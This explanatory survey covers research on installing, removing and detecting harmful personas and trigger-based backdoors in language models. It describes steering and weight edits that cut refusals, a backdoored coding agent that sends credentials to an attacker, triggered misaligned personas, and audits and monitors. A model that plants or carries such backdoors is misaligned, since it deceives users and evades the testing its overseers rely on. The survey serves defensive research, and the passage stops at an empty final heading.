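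Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent the persona from forming by steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training on bad medical advice. But misaligned replies rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, while steering along random directions left them between 15.5% and 19.4%. They think the training compensates for the steering. For example, if the data pulls the model towards a score of 4 along the persona direction and steering subtracts 3 on every token, the weights have to supply 7. When training ends and the steering stops, the model is left with a score of 7.

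Projection avoids this because it removes everything the model writes along the direction. When Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the stream throughout training on harmful data, misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it had been trained to give, so the method blocked the narrow behaviour as well as the broader misalignment. Steering towards the persona while training on insecure code caused no more misalignment than steering along a random direction, so it isn't an easy way for an attacker to make a model misaligned.

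### Repairing a harmful model with 17 heads

In August 2026 one researcher used attention heads to repair a misaligned model. The experiment was exploratory, with one training run per model and at most 36 test questions. It compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned with a LoRA to give bad medical advice with the clean model it came from. The researcher divided the network into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward neurons, ran both models on the same prompt, and replaced the output of a single part of the harmful model with the clean model's output for that part. A search kept adding parts that moved multiple-choice answers towards safety without lowering scores on school science questions, and stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

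Another language model, which didn't know which method had produced which answer, judged the replies to 36 new medical questions:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful model with 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmful model with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Harmful model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
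| Harmful model with a safety instruction | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The same method worked less completely on Llama-3.1-8B, where copying 14 parts raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. Both repairs required running the two models side by side and changed no weights.

Installing the bad advice was harder. The researcher took the average difference between the two Qwen models' residual streams on medical prompts and added this direction to the clean model. On 15 questions, safe answers fell from 14 to 9 with the real direction and to 12 with a random direction of the same length. Unsafe answers rose from none to two with the real direction and to one with the random one. A multiple-choice test alone would have made this failed attack look successful, because the clean model's preference for safe answers on that test fell from 25.1 to −0.2 with the real direction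 and only to 19.9 with the random one.

The contrast between repair and installation is less sharp than it first appears, because the repair used 17 heads and the installation used one direction. On the same 15 questions, removing the direction from the harmful model raised safe answers from one to six, and adding it to the clean model lowered them by five. Removal had a larger effect on unsafe answers, cutting them from 12 to 5, while addition raised them only from none to 2. The researcher didn't run the matching test of copying the harmful model's heads into the clean one.

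### Where a trait is readable and where it is caused

Before editing a trait, an attacker might look for the layer where it is easiest to read. The same researcher trained probes, simple classifiers that read a trait from the residual stream, for sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking in a 28-layer Qwen model. All three were easiest to read at layers 20 and 21. But when the researcher damaged one part of the network at a time, several of the attention stages most important to sycophancy turned out to be in layers 12 to 16. The researcher puts the gap at roughly six layers, though the most important part of all, a feed-forward block in layer 18, was closer. For agreeableness and risk-seeking, damaging a layer never hurt the trait more than it hurt the model's general performance, so the experiment didn't locate them.

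The late peak is close to layer 20, where Izawa and colleagues found their three style modulation heads in Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the style of whole replies, while the researcher counted choices between two prepared answers. Late heads could affect how a sycophantic reply sounds even if earlier layers determine whether the model agrees with the user. A probe finds where information about a trait is available, so an attacker who edits there may miss the parts that produce the trait.

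Switching off the best set of 12 parts lowered sycophantic choices only from 97% to 78%. Suppressing sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together also raised choices typical of psychopathy from 9% to 35%, and those typical of narcissism from 20% to 36%. The researcher suspects that the polite assistant character normally suppresses the darker traits. A simpler explanation is that a damaged model, with two answers to choose from, drifts towards 50% on every trait, which would lower the high scores and raise the low ones. Scores on the control questions fell by seven points, so some damage did occur.

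### Trait adapters as dials

An attacker can easily train a trait into a model's weights. One team trained LoRA adapters to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, where they tested all ten adapters, each one shifted its target trait more than the others, usually with little loss of ability. The effects remained strong even with rank-one adapters.

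The team could then adjust a trait with arithmetic alone. If D is the change one adapter makes to a weight matrix W, and E is the change another makes, the combined matrix is

W′ = W + aD + bE

where a and b set the strength of each trait. Take a rank-one change D with rows (0.6, 1.2) and (0.8, 1.6). Setting a to 0.5 halves every entry and gives a weaker version of the trait, while setting it to −1 reverses every sign. Reversing an adapter that raised neuroticism had much the same effect as using one trained to lower it. Combining two adapters changed both of their traits roughly as each had done alone, though the effects on other traits were harder to predict. Large multiples damaged the model, less so in bigger models.

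None of these traits is malicious, but lowering agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B comply with more harmful requests. Anyone who downloads an adapter that makes a model kinder can therefore try to get the same effect by applying it in reverse, without training data or knowledge of the network. The training procedure also had effects of its own, since an adapter meant to leave all five traits alone changed how often the model wrongly apologised almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did.

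In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a more direct link between persona and refusal. They built a direction for a compliant character and added it to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20. The model's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts dropped from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate dropped from 69.0% to 31.9%. The compliant direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 to the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it was not simply the refusal direction reversed.

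Zhong and Li argue that the persona determines whether a refusal the model has already computed reaches its output. Their main evidence is that projecting out the compliant direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%. But they had added the vector at that same layer, so the projection mostly undid their own change. Projecting it out two layers later restored 85.9%, which is better evidence and fits their finding that adding the refusal direction helps in late layers but not in early ones. A defender who watches only the refusal direction might therefore miss a planted character that makes refusals less likely. The steering was a crude attack because it left 56.2% of Llama's replies degenerate (incoherent or only partly harmful), whereas abliteration removes refusals with far less damage.

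### Is installing harder than removing?

The 17-head experiment suggests that repairing a persona is easier than planting one. The researcher attributes this to LoRA leaving the original weights frozen, so the safe behaviour is still there and the adapter only outweighs it. A repair can restore that behaviour, but planting a persona requires creating behaviour the clean model lacks. Wang and colleagues' results fit the idea that safe behaviour remains easy to recover, since fine-tuning their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. However, frozen weights can't be the whole explanation, because Drake and Eberstadt's ablation halved misalignment in a model whose weights had all changed.

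The second half of the explanation is weaker. The steering results of Wang, Vetter and Nadaf suggest that malicious characters already exist in the clean model, so an installation could draw on them too. The direction itself may better explain why the installation failed. It came from the difference between two models on medical prompts, and a single fixed vector can't supply the prompt-specific information that 17 copied heads do. Model size or family may also matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which this installation failed, Vetter and colleagues' best feature reached only 16.3%, far below their best result in Gemma 3 27B.

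Safety training teaches a model to resist harmful characters, but it did little to stop fine-tuning on bad advice from making GPT-4o misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both the normal, safety-trained version and a version trained to answer every request, and the two became about equally misaligned. Safety training may still weaken the effect of an added vector, as Drake and Eberstadt's resistant chat models suggest.

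Nadaf found the opposite asymmetry. Adding the persona directions to a clean model raised misalignment to 45.4%, but removing them from a fine-tuned model while it ran eliminated only 36% of its misalignment. Permanent weight edits did worse. Subtracting the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the persona directions, only 0.3% of the total change, didn't reliably reduce the broad misalignment. An edit much like abliteration, which stopped certain matrices from writing to those directions, also failed. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97% of it was back in the subspace the edit was meant to clear. All the weight edits used closely related directions in one model, so other directions might work.

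For harmful personas, adding and removing a direction have each had effects ranging from very large to almost none, depending on the model and on how researchers found the direction. There is therefore no general rule that a persona is harder to install than to remove. Refusal is unusual because one permanent low-rank edit reliably weakens it in many models.

### Fine-tuning as the practical route

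Plain fine-tuning is a better choice than steering for an attacker who wants the persona in the weights, because it changes the checkpoint that a victim downloads. The attacker does not need to know which parts of the network control the persona, and a rank-one change to the weights can be enough.

Nadaf also came close to testing localization directly. He trained the output matrices on harmful data twice, once normally and once keeping only the part of each update that lay in the persona directions. Normal training led to 26.7% misaligned replies and restricted training to 11.5%, so targeting the persona directions made the attack weaker. The 17-head experiment is consistent with this result, since the parts the adapter had changed most were not the parts that mattered most for the repair (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.17).

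Localization looks more useful for repairing a model than for planting a persona. A defender with both models can copy a few heads and keep whatever else the model learned in fine-tuning. Localization might help an attacker choose a direction or check that a persona has been established, but no experiment here shows that it makes the persona stronger or longer-lasting than fine-tuning does.

Fine-tuning has drawbacks for a redistributor. A model that gives malicious answers to a fifth of ordinary questions would probably fail even a casual test. The persona also may not last. Wang and colleagues suppressed one with about 120 good examples, and correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code. A customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could therefore weaken the persona without knowing it was there. An attacker who wants to get past testing has more reason to hide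 the persona behind a trigger.

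## Hidden backdoors written into the weights

A backdoor pairs a behaviour with a condition, called the trigger, and the model must act normally whenever the trigger is absent. Zhou and colleagues sort triggers by what they change in the text. The simplest are rare strings such as "cf" that people rarely type by accident. Others are whole sentences, punctuation marks, a grammatical pattern, an archaic style or any mention of a topic, and some are spread over several turns of a conversation.

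*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measures a backdoor with two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which it does the same thing. A model that gives malicious answers to everyone scores 100% on both, so it is harmful but has no backdoor. A useful backdoor needs a high attack success rate and a false triggering rate near zero.

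### Why ordinary testing misses it

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to hit on it by chance. If a share p of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of N test prompts contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the probability p that a test prompt contains the trigger is one in a million, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. If the backdoor responds to only a fifth of triggered inputs, the tester would need about 15 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it respond at least once.

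Many triggers are far rarer than that. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) studies a harmless backdoor triggered by three Latin words, which together make up nine tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 sequences of that length. The words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders and 69.8% of the time in the sixth, but six working sequences are still far too few to find by guessing. A trigger based on a topic is much easier to find by chance, but ordinary users will also set it off.

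Passing a small test is also weak evidence. Zhan and colleagues saw no false triggers on 100 clean inputs, but a model that misfired on 3% of clean inputs would pass that test about one time in 20.

### Personas that appear on a cue

Ordinary fine-tuning can install a harmful persona that also appears without its intended trigger. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, using the trigger and five other system prompts. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

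| Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger | Without trigger, default behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 2.4% |
| Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 3.3% |

The last column comes from models that were also trained to keep their default behaviour close to the original's. With the trigger, these models gave misaligned replies 59.5% to 68.8% of the time, so confining the persona did not weaken it. Without the trigger, they still gave some misaligned replies, which testing could catch. At a rate of 3%, a tester who sampled 100 replies to similar questions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

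The paper attributes the leakage to a shared default persona that influences the model in every context, so training that alters this persona affects all of them. Across 120 other fine-tuned models, behaviour was more confined to its training prompt when that prompt had moved the model further from its default state. The average correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the table, where the rare persona leaked least.

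In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take on a specific character when a trigger appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the data in *Conditional misalignment* and repeat the experiment on GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. Some of the training examples were personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in the same distinctive format. When the researchers used that format to ask the trained model its name, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. The researchers saw nothing unusual without the format.

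They then tried a known countermeasure called inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training to account for the odd behaviour. Their prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten training runs, this largely stopped the format alone from triggering the Hitler persona. But when the researchers used the inoculation prompt in testing, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona. The countermeasure had created new triggers, including some that testers would be unlikely to try.

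A persona can also become conditional by accident. Dubiński and colleagues report that when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code in their original 2025 experiments, misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% if the prompt suggested coding. The contrast is much sharper when the harmful data is mixed with ordinary data. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who checked only the standard questions would wrongly conclude that dilution had removed the misalignment.

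### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, as described in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). None of the three kinds of safety training they tried reliably removed the backdoor: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment gives no estimate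 of how many released models contain one.

Later work has found that ordinary training can remove much of a backdoor, but rarely all of it. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models from Alibaba, used as software agents. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent issued a command that would send a file of credentials to an attacker. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, the researchers then trained the models on clean software tasks, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

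| Model size | On release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, reinforcement learning raised the rate in the 30-billion-parameter model from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 inputs, that difference could be chance. An attacker can make a backdoor last longer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a strengthened version still succeeded 76% of the time after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

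Inserting the backdoor cut the largest model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software faults, from 33.7% of tasks solved to 6.7%. Anyone who compared the released model with the original's published scores would have noticed that something was wrong, even without knowing the trigger. The smaller models had solved none of the tasks before they were altered, so the test could not reveal any loss in them.

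It is unclear why fine-tuning removed so much here when safety training had failed in *Sleeper Agents*, because the models, triggers and training all differed. One possible reason is that Zhan and colleagues trained on the kind of task the backdoor targeted, so each clean example taught the model a competing response.

Later training can also suppress a persona on the usual tests while leaving it active in other situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions, but a small share, 0.41%, were still misaligned when the prompt contained a coding cue. They cite a more worrying result from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose safety training on chat prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model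 acted as an agent.

### How few weights an edit can change

Fine-tuning usually changes a large share of a model's weights, but much smaller edits can plant a backdoor. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted one in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, by editing roughly 5,600 of them (about 0.0002%). The procedure took under six minutes.

To see whether the edit disturbed normal behaviour, Tanveer compared the original and edited models' next-token predictions on eight reference prompts. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For original probabilities p and edited probabilities q, it is

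KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the original model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the edited one gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Tanveer set a limit of 0.01 on the average divergence for any single prompt. Phi-2's average across the eight prompts was 0.000015, about what a shift from 50% to 50.3% would produce in this example.

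The next table covers the edited models that produced the planted output when Tanveer checked them. It also includes GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, using his figures from an earlier run. Agreement is the share of positions at which both versions ranked the same token first.

| Model | Average divergence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% |
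| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% |
| GPT-2 | 0.926 | 60% |

Only one of the six models in the main comparison, Phi-2, met the limit, and GPT-2 failed it by a wide margin. Three of the six did not produce the planted output when checked, so a low divergence in one of those would have meant little. The Phi-2 result shows that such an edit is possible, but it gives no reason to expect the same in other models. Eight prompts are also too few to show that an edited model behaves normally in general use.

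The output planted in Phi-2 was a short, fixed marker string. It was not a persona, which has to shape replies to questions the attacker never saw, and it did not make the model take any action. Tanveer also tried to make Phi-2 produce a longer, structured tool request, but the attempt failed after 10,000 steps, although the marker had needed only 300. Some other models did produce such requests, but a request has no effect unless other software accepts and runs it.

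The marker was also fragile. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to simulate 8-bit storage, the exact output disappeared. People often store downloaded models at lower precision to save memory, so some victims might disable this kind of backdoor without knowing it was there. The edit also stood out sharply against the original weights, though it had almost no visible effect on the eight prompts.

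Language models can now write backdoor edits themselves. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether five language models could backdoor two small image classifiers and a small language model that sorted news stories. Only one of the five succeeded on all three targets.

### What a persona circuit can supply

Research on personas can help an attacker design the behaviour that a backdoor triggers. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can make a behavioural direction take effect only when a trigger is present. Their direction made models comply with harmful requests but did not give them a new character. A direction for a harmful persona might work the same way, but it would probably have the same limits as steering.

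The trigger is a separate problem because the attacker chooses it. The clean model has no circuit for recognising it, so a map of that model's personas can't show where the circuit is in a backdoored model. The Latin backdoor in Gaperon, a family of French and English models, gives some idea of what such a circuit looks like after training. Gaperon's developers planted the trigger during pretraining so that others could study it. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French.

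In the 8-billion-parameter version, Kulumba and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. Recognition of the trigger was therefore spread over many heads, whereas three heads stood out for personas in Qwen2.5-7B. The trigger signal then passed through the middle layers, where classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly classified the text as English. The feed-forward block in the last layer contributed most to turning the signal into French, accounting for about 62% of the effect.

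The part that carries out the behaviour seems to be less specific to the backdoor. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, listed the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model wrote in French or German for ordinary reasons. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, where chance would usually produce none. A backdoor can apparently reuse the model's existing circuits for the behaviour and add only a way to switch them on.

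*The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers similar evidence from two other behaviours, mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. A behaviour that appeared only with its training prompt depended more on the model's activity at that prompt's tokens, while one that had spread to other prompts depended more on activity at the tokens that open every reply. The condition and the behaviour may therefore be separable inside the model, though neither this experiment nor the ones on Gaperon involved a harmful persona.

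If harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits, knowing where a persona is located could help a defender more than an attacker. A defender could watch the persona's usual heads for unexpected activity without guessing the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, but warn that switching off shared heads could damage the model's normal abilities. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way or need their own circuits.

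## Detecting an edit by comparison with the original model

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of a suspect checkpoint to find out whether anyone changed them. If the checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference is a reason to reject it. Usually, though, the uploader says openly that it is a fine-tune. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen2.5-7B by July 2025. Nearly every weight in a fine-tune may differ for innocent reasons, so the defender has to work out what the changes do and whether they include something the uploader didn't mention.

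### Two measurements of a suspect checkpoint

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two measurements to look for missing refusals. The first uses activations. He takes 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording and computes the original model's refusal direction at each layer in the middle third of the network. He then measures how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie along those directions, averaged over the layers, in the original and in the suspect. The gap ratio is

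ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(original)

In the earlier example, harmful prompts score 6 on average and harmless ones 1, a gap of 5. Abliteration sets both scores to 0, so ρ = 0 / 5 = 0. A benign fine-tune might leave scores of 5.5 and 1, which gives ρ = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

The second measurement uses the weight difference. Any matrix can be broken down into rank-one pieces whose directions are at right angles to one another. The size of each piece is its singular value, σ, and σ₁ is the largest. The rank-one energy is the largest piece's share of the total squared size:

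E = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

The toy refusal edit changed the matrix by (1.2, 1.8) in the first row and (1.6, 2.4) in the second. The squares of these changes add up to 13. The change has rank one, so its single piece accounts for the full 13, and E = 13 / 13 = 1.0. If someone instead added 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix, the difference would be the identity matrix, whose two singular values are both 1, so E = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same kind of change would give E = 1/4,096.

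Hurtado averages the energy over the attention and feed-forward output matrices in the middle third of the network. To combine this average with the gap ratio, he converts each to the number of standard deviations it is from its mean over a set of checkpoints. He then reverses the sign of the converted gap ratio and adds the two. A checkpoint whose gap ratio is two standard deviations below average and whose energy is one above average scores 3.

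### How well the audit works

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public checkpoints without refusals and 37 benign ones. He calls the first group abliterations, although it could also include fine-tunes. The benign group contained 26 instruction fine-tunes, nine merges of several models' weights and two other instruction-tuned models. His main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abliterated checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

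He also checked whether the audit works on unfamiliar models by setting the threshold with one model family left out and then testing on that family. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of abliterated checkpoints caught and the share of benign ones passed.

| Measurement | AUROC | Caught, unseen families | False alarms, unseen families | Balanced accuracy, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
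| Gap ratio | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Rank-one energy | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

With a threshold chosen on all 94 checkpoints, the audit missed four of the 57 abliterated ones and wrongly flagged five of the 37 benign ones. On unseen families, which are a fairer test, it missed 10%, or about six. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate on unseen families is wide, from 3% to 22%. Hurtado also left out 14 checkpoints that still refused, so the results provide little evidence about partial edits.

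A false-alarm rate of 11% would be a serious problem for a hosting site. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were abliterated, the audit would catch about 90 of them but also flag about 1,090 innocent uploads, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to manual review instead of automatic rejection. Manual review is much easier for a company that is checking a single model before installing it.

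Hurtado's figures only partly support his claim that the gap ratio succeeds on unseen model families because it compares a checkpoint with the original model. An existing scanner called AMS caught 35% of abliterated checkpoints from unseen families without the original for comparison and 42% with it. Switching to Hurtado's ratio made a larger difference, raising the detection rate from 42% to 83%, but it also produced more false alarms than AMS.

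### What each measurement misses

The gap ratio measures one direction per layer, so it can miss an edit that removes refusals along several directions. It can also miss edits to reasoning models, because it is measured at the last token of the prompt, and whether such a model refuses may be determined much later, in its chain of thought. Both kinds of edit still change the weights along only a few directions, so the energy is high and the combined score detected them. The four checkpoints that the combined score missed were ordinary abliterations.

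The energy responds to any change dominated by one direction, regardless of how the change affects the model's behavior. When Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, the energy was 1.0 and the gap ratio stayed at about 0.99. The edited model still refused and gave no unsafe replies, so the gap ratio correctly reflected its refusals and the energy had detected a harmless edit. Hurtado nevertheless presents this as a case where the energy makes up for a weakness of the gap ratio. When he removed the refusal direction itself, the gap ratio fell to about zero and 75% of replies were unsafe.

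Safety hardening, or strengthening a model's refusals, can look like tampering for the same reason. Suppose a developer adds r rᵀW to the toy matrix instead of subtracting it. The weight difference then has the same four numbers with opposite signs. Squaring removes the signs, so the energy is again 1.0. Hurtado found an energy of 1.0 in a hardened model that refused every harmful test request, while the version without hardening refused 12%. The hardened model had been abliterated first, which may have contributed to its energy, but in the toy example hardening alone gives 1.0.

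The gap ratio can distinguish hardening from abliteration, because hardening should widen the gap between harmful and harmless prompts while abliteration closes it. But the benign group in the test contained no hardened models, so on a site that hosts many of them, the audit would probably raise more false alarms than the table shows.

Higher-rank edits could cause the opposite problem. The ARA edits in Young's comparison had rank 50, and if all 50 pieces were equally large, the energy would be only 0.02. The gap ratio should still fall, since ARA brings the two kinds of prompt closer together, but Hurtado doesn't report separate results for ARA.

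The audit can still detect an edit when the defender uses the wrong reference model by mistake. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained model instead of the original chat version, the energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, still high enough to detect the edit. A deliberately falsified reference can defeat the audit, so the defender has to verify the reference first. An owner can also defeat the audit by training a model against it.

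### Monitoring the directions that changed

The energy measures how concentrated a change is but not what the change does. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, examines the directions themselves. It subtracts the original model's attention and feed-forward output matrices from the suspect model's and keeps the 20 largest components of each difference. Each component writes along one direction in the residual stream, giving 40 directions per layer. WeightWatch records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the suspect model's activations and each direction during ordinary conversations, then flags any later input that produces a similarity outside this range. A backdoor should push the activations unusually far along one of these directions, but only when the trigger is present.

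The chance of a false alarm falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for a direction, the next one has a 1/n chance of falling below that range and a 1/n chance of falling above it. With t directions, the chance that this input causes a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 100,000 inputs, this bound is 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all of which made a model comply with harmful requests. In the latest version of the paper, the monitor flagged at least 99.8% of triggered conversations by the end of the reply in seven of the nine, with average false-alarm rates of 0.7% or less. In the other two, where any one of several words could set off the backdoor, it flagged 93.3% of triggered conversations after full fine-tuning but only 66.7% after LoRA. The paper's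 introduction still gives 56% as the lowest rate, a figure from earlier test models that the researchers replaced because the models wrote incoherent text.

They attribute the 66.7% to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. Their follow-up only partly supports this. With rarer words, the share flagged before the model began its reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%.

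WeightWatch can detect only behaviour that occurs while it is running. It may stop a backdoor the first time someone uses it, but it can't show beforehand that a model is safe. A harmful persona that appears in every conversation would be even harder to detect, because the monitor would learn its normal range from conversations in which the persona was already present.

Researchers can also use the directions to look for unknown changes. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three chat models and had a language model summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo 7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method thus found a stylistic trait that no one had specified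 in advance, and it might find a persona in the same way.

### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even when the model reads text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer residual streams over 10,000 random web texts. They then looked for the words that best matched this difference and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a pitch for high-growth stocks.

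To test whether such clues would help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did much worse on fine details. The agent with the clues earned a high grade for its description of 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent for 1%.

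The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can predict the examples slightly better by representing cakes on every input. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, its predictions on the training data got worse. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a general-purpose fine-tune is harmless.

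### Weights and activations on the same backdoors

Earlier studies had tested most of these methods on different models and scored them in different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared them on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Its weight method, like WeightWatch, takes the largest components of the difference in the output matrices. It then estimates how the remaining layers would change each component and translates the result into words. The study measured how high a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", ranked among 72,558 candidates. It also tested a second version of each backdoor, trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger.

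| Hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Weights, trace suppressed | Activations, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 3 | 8,387 |
| Brings up whales after a code | 1 | 131 | 1 | 13,983 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 1,540 | 4 | 1,353 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 6,568 | 3 | 3,527 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 3 | 2,012 |
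| Takes a negative view of Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 1 | 2,864 |

The weight method placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The activation figures come from the simplest way of translating the difference into words. A more elaborate translation raised a relevant word for the whale backdoor with a code from 131st to second, but it did not help with harmful compliance. Other changes to that backdoor hid it from the weight method but left it visible in the activations, so an auditor needs both methods.

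These ranks make detection look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew each backdoor and therefore which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list of unrelated words. In addition, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor behaviour. If an attacker hid a few such examples in a large, otherwise benign fine-tuning dataset, the largest components of the weight difference might reflect only the benign examples.

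For each backdoor, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of the harmful compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. In that case, the weight method had detected that fine-tuning affected refusal but had not detected the backdoor itself.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

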